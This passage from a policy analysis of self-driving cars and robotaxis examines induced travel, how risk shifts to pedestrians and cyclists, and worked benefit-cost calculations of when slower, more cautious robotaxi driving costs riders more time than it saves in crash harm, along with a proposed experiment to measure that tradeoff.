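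The 40 percent could be too low or too high. It covers only commuting, not midday trips or deliveries. Shiller now also thinks that time in one's own car is more pleasant than time on a train, which would add more miles. The figure could be too high because the simulation assumes everyone owns a self-driving car. The evidence that people mind travel time less in a self-driving car is fairly good for private cars but weak for robotaxis, so robotaxis give people less reason to move to a distant suburb, though they add miles by driving empty between customers. Cautious cars that take longer for each trip also give people less reason to travel further, so slow driving would reduce this problem while adding to others.

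Reimers and Shiller assumed that self-driving cars take up as much road space as human-driven ones. *Introducing Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of Toronto, assumes more optimistically that connected cars smooth the flow of traffic. It finds that travel times in Toronto may fall even as traffic grows, but that social welfare is highest when only part of the fleet drives itself, because the cars' comfort can draw too much traffic onto the roads. Automated cars leave long gaps at city speeds, which fits Reimers and Shiller's assumption for Boston better, and they may take up even more road space than that assumption allows.

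Extra miles also benefit the people who travel them. A blind person gains from being able to visit a friend alone, but that trip appears in Geary and Danks's arithmetic only as added risk. They recognise this, and suggest that a regulator might knowingly accept some added deaths for the sake of mobility. They also suggest a higher safety bar, or permits that grow with the safety record, for example 10,000 more cars for each percentage point of improvement. With such permits, a regulator would not have to choose between RAND's early and late launches, because the cars could go on sale early and stay few until their safety record improved.

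### Who bears the new risks

All these models add up lives, so they can miss a transfer of risk from some people to others. Suppose that of every 100 people killed on the roads, 65 are in vehicles and 35 are on foot or on bicycles. Self-driving cars that cut deaths in vehicles by 25 percent but raised deaths among pedestrians and cyclists by 18 percent would be 10 percent safer overall. They would meet RAND's lower standard while killing six more people who had never chosen to ride in them. Waymo's record doesn't show this pattern, since its pedestrian injury crashes have fallen even more steeply than its others, but another company's cars could shift risk this way and still be safer on average.

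The average driver is also a misleading benchmark for a careful driver. Geary and Danks report that more than 28 percent of American road deaths in 2016 were due to alcohol. Since drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, a sober driver's death rate is probably about 28 percent below the average. A sober driver who switched to a car only 10 percent safer than the average would therefore face a death rate 25 percent higher than before, while a drunk driver who switched would be far safer. The total number of lives saved would depend on who bought the car, but RAND assumes that every replaced mile carries the average risk.

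If self-driving cars improve by driving on public roads, people who live where companies launch first bear the early mistakes, while drivers everywhere benefit later. A pedestrian in Washington or San Francisco cannot opt out of sharing the street with these cars. Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm. Trevellyan (2026) reports in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* that the council asked for more safeguards after months of headlines about driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for the passenger or for people at the kerb without the car hitting anything.

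Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, wants regulators to hold driverless cars to the standard of airliners, whose passengers almost never die in crashes, while about 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Airlines achieved their safety record over decades of carrying passengers, as investigators examined each crash and regulators acted on what they found. The comparison is a good argument for independently investigating every serious robotaxi crash and for publishing results separately for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the cars off the road until they are as safe as airliners.

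Compensation can also be arranged in advance. De Rugy describes a system Britain adopted in 2018 that insures the vehicle instead of the driver. The insurer pays the victim directly, then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. A pedestrian hurt by a car that is still learning would not have to prove a software error in court before being paid.

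## When extra caution does net harm, a worked calculation

American transport officials already value delay and deaths in dollars in the same calculation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides for grant applicants, gives the example of a railway crossing where trains hold up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each and have killed seven people in ten years. At $21.80 an hour and 1.52 people per car, the delay costs $403,155 a year. At $13.7 million per death, the deaths cost $9.59 million a year, about 24 times as much. A bridge over the tracks would end both the delay and the deaths, but a cautious robotaxi is harder to judge because it reduces crash harm by adding delay.

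The calculations below are examples that use published figures, not measurements. Prices are in 2024 dollars unless stated otherwise, so a death is valued at $13.7 million instead of the 2025 figure of $14.2 million.

### The Los Angeles trip in dollars

In the 2024 Forbes test, the average Waymo trip took 18 minutes 38 seconds longer than the same trip with a human driver, and the car took 3.8 minutes longer to arrive. Federal guidance counts a minute of waiting as two minutes of riding, so the rider's loss is:

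18.63 minutes × $21.80 ÷ 60 = $6.77

3.8 minutes × $43.60 ÷ 60 = $2.76

The total is $9.53. Pricing the wait at the $26 an hour that Lyft's customers revealed would bring it down to $8.42.

The rider also paid more. According to Landymore's *Study Finds Self-Driving Waymos Are More Expensive Than Taxis*, the average human-driven ride cost $28.14 and the Waymo cost $9.50 more, or $3.87 more if the customer would have tipped the human driver 20 percent. Adding the $9.53 of lost time brings the rider's total loss to between $13.40 and $19.03. But the extra fare goes to Waymo, so for society it is mostly a transfer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) leaves such payments out of its totals for the same reason. The lost time is a loss to society, so $9.53 is the amount to compare with crash harm.

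A shorter delay of five minutes costs $1.82 if the rider spends it in the car and $3.63 if they spend it waiting.

### Crash harm per mile

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) last estimated the total harm from American crashes for 2019. Its report *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* puts the economic cost, which includes medical bills, lost work, property damage and congestion, at $340 billion. Adding the value of lost life and health raises the total to $1.37 trillion, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Study* (2023).

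Dividing the total harm by the miles driven gives the harm per mile. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) lists 36,355 deaths in 2019, at 1.11 per 100 million miles, which implies 3.28 trillion miles and about 42 cents of harm per mile. The official value of a statistical life (VSL) rose from $10.9 million to $13.7 million between 2019 and 2024, and scaling the harm by the same proportion gives about 53 cents. Deaths make up only 15 of the 53 cents, so counting deaths alone would miss most of the harm.

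The death rate in 2025 was 1.10, almost the same as in 2019, so the figure doesn't need correcting for safer roads yet. It may soon, because a robotaxi's advantage is worth less as human driving gets safer. The rate in the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, down from 1.05 a year earlier, and NHTSA counts 16 quarters of falling deaths in a row.

The national average mixes freeways and country roads with the city streets that robotaxis mostly use. A second estimate starts from Waymo's human benchmark for Los Angeles, which is 2.49 injury crashes per million miles. The 2024 federal guidance values an average injury crash at $329,500 in 2023 dollars, or about $342,000 in 2024 dollars, which gives 85 cents a mile. This counts the full cost of each crash, although most involve two cars, because avoiding a crash also spares the people in the other car. The estimate is probably too high, since the benchmark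 includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, which tend to be minor.

### How much delay the safety gain is worth

If a robotaxi cuts crash harm by a fraction *e* compared with a human driver, and *h* is the human driver's harm per mile, the delay at which time lost equals safety gained is:

break-even minutes = miles × *h* × *e* ÷ value of a minute

The Los Angeles times fit a trip of about ten miles, which a human driver would cover at 39 mph and the Waymo at 18 mph. At 53 cents of expected harm a mile and an 82 percent reduction, the robotaxi prevents $4.35 of harm on that trip. A minute of riding is worth 36 cents, so the break-even delay is 12 minutes, or a little over a minute per mile. A five-minute delay costs $1.82, well below the safety gain. The delay in the Forbes test costs $9.53, equivalent to 26 minutes of riding, so the trip loses $5.18 more in time than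 it gains in safety.

Different safety figures move the threshold by a few minutes.

| Assumption about safety | Harm prevented on ten miles | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 82 percent safer, all Waymo cities | $4.35 | 12.0 minutes |
| 68 percent safer, police-reportable crashes | $3.60 | 9.9 minutes |
| 65 percent safer, Waymo's injury crashes in Los Angeles | $3.45 | 9.5 minutes |
| Human driver who is never affected by alcohol | $3.29 | 9.0 minutes |
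| Los Angeles injury crashes at $342,000 each | $5.57 | 15.3 minutes |
| A robotaxi that never crashes | $5.30 | 14.6 minutes |

The 68 percent figure comes from IIHS and corresponds to 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The alcohol row adjusts for Uber drivers usually being sober. NHTSA attributes 20 percent of economic crash costs to alcohol, and the row subtracts all of that from the human driver's harm. That is too much, because a sober driver can still be hit by a drunk one.

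Even a robotaxi that never crashed could not make up for losing 26 minutes, because perfect safety would be worth only 23 minutes at the higher estimate of 85 cents a mile. A human driver in Los Angeles would probably have taken a freeway, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on the streets the Waymo used, so the real safety gain was smaller than any of these estimates.

Riders may still have other reasons to take a Waymo across Los Angeles, but safety alone would not justify the time.

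Pricing caution requires comparing today's robotaxi with a bolder version of the same car. At 82 percent safer than human drivers, today's robotaxi causes about 9.5 cents of crash harm a mile. If a bolder version finished the ten-mile trip five minutes sooner, it would save 18 cents of time a mile. The careful version would then be worth keeping only if the bolder one caused more than 28 cents of harm a mile, about three times as much as today's car. If caution accounted for the full $9.53 gap on the trip, that threshold would be $1.05 a mile, twice the harm the average human driver causes. Some of the gap has other causes, such as having too few cars to reach customers quickly, and that part should not count against caution.

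### When a precaution adds crashes

Extra caution can increase total injuries, because some riders will switch to more dangerous cars. It can therefore be a mistake even for a regulator who thinks time should not be traded against injuries at all.

Let *h* again be the human driver's crash harm per mile, *a* the robotaxi's, and *q* the number of miles robotaxis drive. A more careful setting cuts *a* by a fraction *c*, but a fraction *m* of the miles moves to human drivers:

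harm before = q × a

harm after = q(1 − m) × a(1 − c) + q × m × h

Harm after is greater than harm before when:

m ÷ (1 − m) × (h − a) ÷ a > c

When few riders leave, the first term almost equals *m*. More caution then does net harm if the percentage of miles lost, multiplied by (*h* − *a*) ÷ *a*, is greater than the percentage cut in the robotaxi's own harm.

A car that is 82 percent safer than human drivers has 18 percent of their crash rate, so the multiplier is 82 ÷ 18, or about 4.6. Losing 1 percent of its miles to human drivers therefore cancels a 4.6 percent safety gain. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 100 million robotaxi miles produce 67 crashes. If a more cautious setting cuts that rate by 4 percent but loses 1 percent of the miles, the remaining 99 million miles produce 63.7 crashes. Human drivers, at 3.77 crashes per million miles, add 3.8 on the lost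 million, for a total of 67.5, slightly more than the original 67.

The multiplier depends heavily on how safe the car already is.

| Robotaxi's harm compared with human drivers | Safety gain cancelled by losing 1 percent of miles | Loss of miles that cancels a perfect precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent lower | 0.1 percent | 90 percent |
| 50 percent lower | 1 percent | 50 percent |
| 65 percent lower | 1.9 percent | 35 percent |
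| 82 percent lower | 4.6 percent | 18 percent |
| 95 percent lower | 19 percent | 5 percent |

The last column gives the share of miles a company can lose before total harm rises, assuming the precaution prevents every robotaxi crash. A company testing a car barely safer than a human driver can make it as slow as it likes, because riders who go back to Uber are almost as safe there. The same setting can do net harm a few years later, after better software has made the car much safer, so companies have a reason to review old precautions every time the crash rate falls. The 95 percent row matches Waymo's record on serious injuries and deaths, though that record contains only about three such crashes.

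This calculation assumes that an average human driver replaces every lost mile. If human drivers replaced only 60 percent of those miles and the other riders stayed home, the multiplier for an 82 percent safer car would fall from 4.6 to 2.3. If they replaced less than 18 percent, losing riders would reduce total harm. Riders who walked home along a dark road instead would raise the multiplier.

The test also doesn't count the time lost by riders who stay. A setting that passes may therefore still not be worth the delay, but one that fails is a bad idea even if riders' time is worth nothing.

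### From minutes to lost riders

Riders' response to price can be used to estimate how many trips a delay would prevent. In the Lyft experiments, a 1 percent rise in price cut requests by 0.59 percent. Five extra minutes in the car are equivalent to a price increase of $1.82, or 4.8 percent of the $37.64 average price of a Waymo ride in the Los Angeles test. At the Lyft elasticity, that delay would reduce trips by 2.9 percent. At a multiplier of 4.6, the robotaxi's crash harm would have to fall by about 13 percent to keep total harm from rising.

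The Lyft figure probably understates how many riders a slow robotaxi would lose, partly because Lyft's fares were lower. Lyft's average fare was about $18 in 2024 dollars, so each extra dollar reduced requests by roughly 3.2 percent. The same response per dollar on a $37.64 trip gives an elasticity of 1.2, about twice the Lyft figure.

Lyft also made changes that customers could hardly notice, since fares differed by 2 or 3 percent between groups and few people check a second app. A customer who sees a 34-minute trip on one app, and knows from experience that the other service takes 15 minutes, does not need to compare carefully. For this customer the two services are close substitutes (each does nearly the same job), and small differences in cost can move many people from one to the other.

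The logit formula for market shares shows how large the effect can be. In that formula, the elasticity for one option is:

θ × fare × (1 − share)

If an extra dollar lowers the odds of choosing the robotaxi by about a tenth (*θ* = 0.1), and the robotaxi has a 20 percent share, the price elasticity of demand on a $37.64 trip is 3. This *θ* is illustrative because nobody has published an estimate for Waymo and Uber.

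| Elasticity | Trips lost to a five-minute delay | Cut in crash harm needed to keep total harm level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59, as Lyft measured it | 2.9 percent | 13 percent |
| 1.2, adjusted for the higher fare | 5.8 percent | 28 percent |
| 3, close substitutes | 14.5 percent | 77 percent |

A delay as costly as the whole Los Angeles gap would drive away 15 percent of riders at the lowest elasticity and 30 percent at the middle one. No safety improvement could compensate for losing 18 percent or more, so none could compensate for the loss at the middle elasticity.

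Waymo's current customers may be less sensitive to delay than this, since many already accept higher fares and longer waits. But the riders lost to a delay are mostly those who were nearly undecided about using Waymo.

The difference between these elasticities mattered to Lyft commercially but had little effect on safety, because a customer who switched to Uber still had a human driver and about the same risk of a crash. When a robotaxi rider switches to a human-driven Uber, the risk of an injury crash rises about fivefold.

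### The full cost of one extra minute

Adding riders' time to the crash harm gives a stricter test. Suppose a more careful setting adds one minute to every ten-mile trip, or six seconds a mile. With the Lyft elasticity, the robotaxi loses 0.57 percent of its trips. For each original trip, the costs are:

| Cost | Cents per trip |
|---|---|
| Time lost by riders who stay | 36.1 |
| Surplus lost by riders who leave | 0.1 |
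| Extra crash harm when those riders go to human drivers | 2.5 |
| Total, before any delay to others | 38.7 |

The robotaxi causes about 95 cents of crash harm on each ten-mile trip, so the extra minute is worthwhile only if it cuts that harm by at least 41 percent. Each 1 percent reduction in crash harm justifies about a second and a half of delay per trip.

Riders' time costs about 14 times as much as the crash harm from lost trips. At the Lyft elasticity, small robotaxi delays mostly waste riders' time. The crash harm from riders switching away becomes important only when a delay is long or riders switch readily.

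Even the 2.5 cents may be too much. According to the slides for grant applicants, analysts should count only the change in external costs and leave out the costs travellers themselves bear on the old and new modes, because travellers have already weighed those in choosing. The 2024 guidance cites an estimate that only 10 percent of crash costs for cars are external. NHTSA's figures suggest a higher share, since people not directly involved in crashes pay about three-quarters of the $340 billion, or 19 percent of the full $1.37 trillion. Either share would reduce the 2.5 cents to less than half a cent, but would lower the required cut in harm only to 39 percent. Riders who don't know how much safer the robotaxi is have not weighed the risk properly, so the full 2.5 cents is the safer assumption.

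The next table changes one input at a time. The last column shows how much the robotaxi's crash harm would have to fall to make the extra minute worthwhile.

| Input | Change from the base case | Cut in crash harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $21.80 an hour, one rider, elasticity 0.59, VSL $13.7 million, no delay to others | 41% |
| Value of time | $16.45 an hour | 31% |
| Value of time | $43.60 an hour, if the rider spends the minute waiting | 82% |
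| Riders in the car | 1.52 instead of 1 | 62% |
| Elasticity | 1.2 | 44% |
| Elasticity | 3 | 52% |
| Where lost trips go | 60 percent to human drivers, the rest stay at home | 40% |
| VSL | Half, $6.85 million | 64% |
| VSL | Double, $27.4 million | 24% |
| Delay to others | One car with 1.52 people loses the same minute | 99% |
| Crash harm per mile | $1.29 for human drivers, 23 cents for the robotaxi | 19% |

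The $16.45 is California's value of time in 2021 dollars, which Caltrans (2026) lists next to the federal one. Changing the VSL changes only the part of crash harm that comes from lost life and health, since hospital bills and repairs stay the same. The last row uses injury crash rates for all of Waymo's cities, priced at $342,000 per crash. That price overstates the benefit of caution, because fewer than 2 percent of Waymo's injury crashes are serious, compared with nearly 6 percent in the human benchmark, so Waymo's should cost less on average.

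Delay to others matters most. If one car is stuck behind the robotaxi for the same minute, the required cut in crashes rises to 99 percent. With three cars stuck, it would exceed 100 percent, which is impossible.

Where lost trips go hardly changes the result, at least for a delay this short. This is convenient because that input is one of the hardest to find out. Even with the lowest value of time and the highest crash harm, the pair most favourable to caution, the required cut is 14 percent.

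Driving at 30 mph instead of 35 on a clear road adds nearly three minutes over ten miles. In the base case, the slower speed would have to prevent 117 percent of the robotaxi's crash harm to be worth the added time, which is impossible. At the higher crash harm in the last row, it would have to prevent 53 percent. The power law that officials in Wales used, with a *k* of 4, predicts a 46 percent reduction, which would nearly justify the added time. But the law describes human drivers, and the right *k* for a robotaxi is unknown.

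Extra caution is easier to justify on streets full of children, because a collision there does far more harm than average and the car is more likely to meet someone in the road. Slowing down near a school for half a minute costs 18 cents of the rider's time. The calculation is a stronger argument against caution applied everywhere, all the time, than against caution in dangerous places.

### The number nobody has measured

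Published sources give a reasonable range for almost every input in the table, but none gives *c*, the share of its own crash harm that a robotaxi avoids with the last unit of caution, such as one more second of following distance or the last 5 mph off its speed. We can't work out *c* from Waymo's 82 percent advantage over human drivers.

A company could measure *c* by randomly switching its cars between caution settings. It should switch them by neighbourhood and hour, as in Lyft's 2017 test, because a cautious car also delays the drivers around it, so cars with different settings on the same street would affect each other's results. The company would need at least three settings, because two would show the benefit of the full increase in caution but not whether half the increase achieves most of that benefit.

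For each block of hours, the company would record trip times, bookings that customers abandoned after seeing the arrival time, the length of the queue behind the car, and crashes. To limit the risk to the public, the company could test only settings more careful than today's. The only added danger would then come from riders switching to human drivers.

Crash data would take the longest to collect, but Waymo only needs enough to detect a large change. Detecting a 10 percent change in its injury crash rate would take about 5 billion miles, and a cut that small would not be worth a minute of delay in any row of the table. Waymo needs to know whether the cut is as large as 41 percent. About 230 million miles, split between two settings, would give an 80 percent chance of a clear answer. That is a little over a year of driving at Waymo's pace in early 2026. Each additional setting would add about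 115 million miles.

Testing the 19 percent threshold in the last row would take about 1.2 billion miles, or six years at the same pace, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. Counting injury crashes also gives a bruise the same weight as a broken spine. A setting that mainly prevents the worst crashes could be worth the added minute without changing the count much, so the company would also need to track severity, for example by using the change in speed at impact, which its cars already estimate for each collision.
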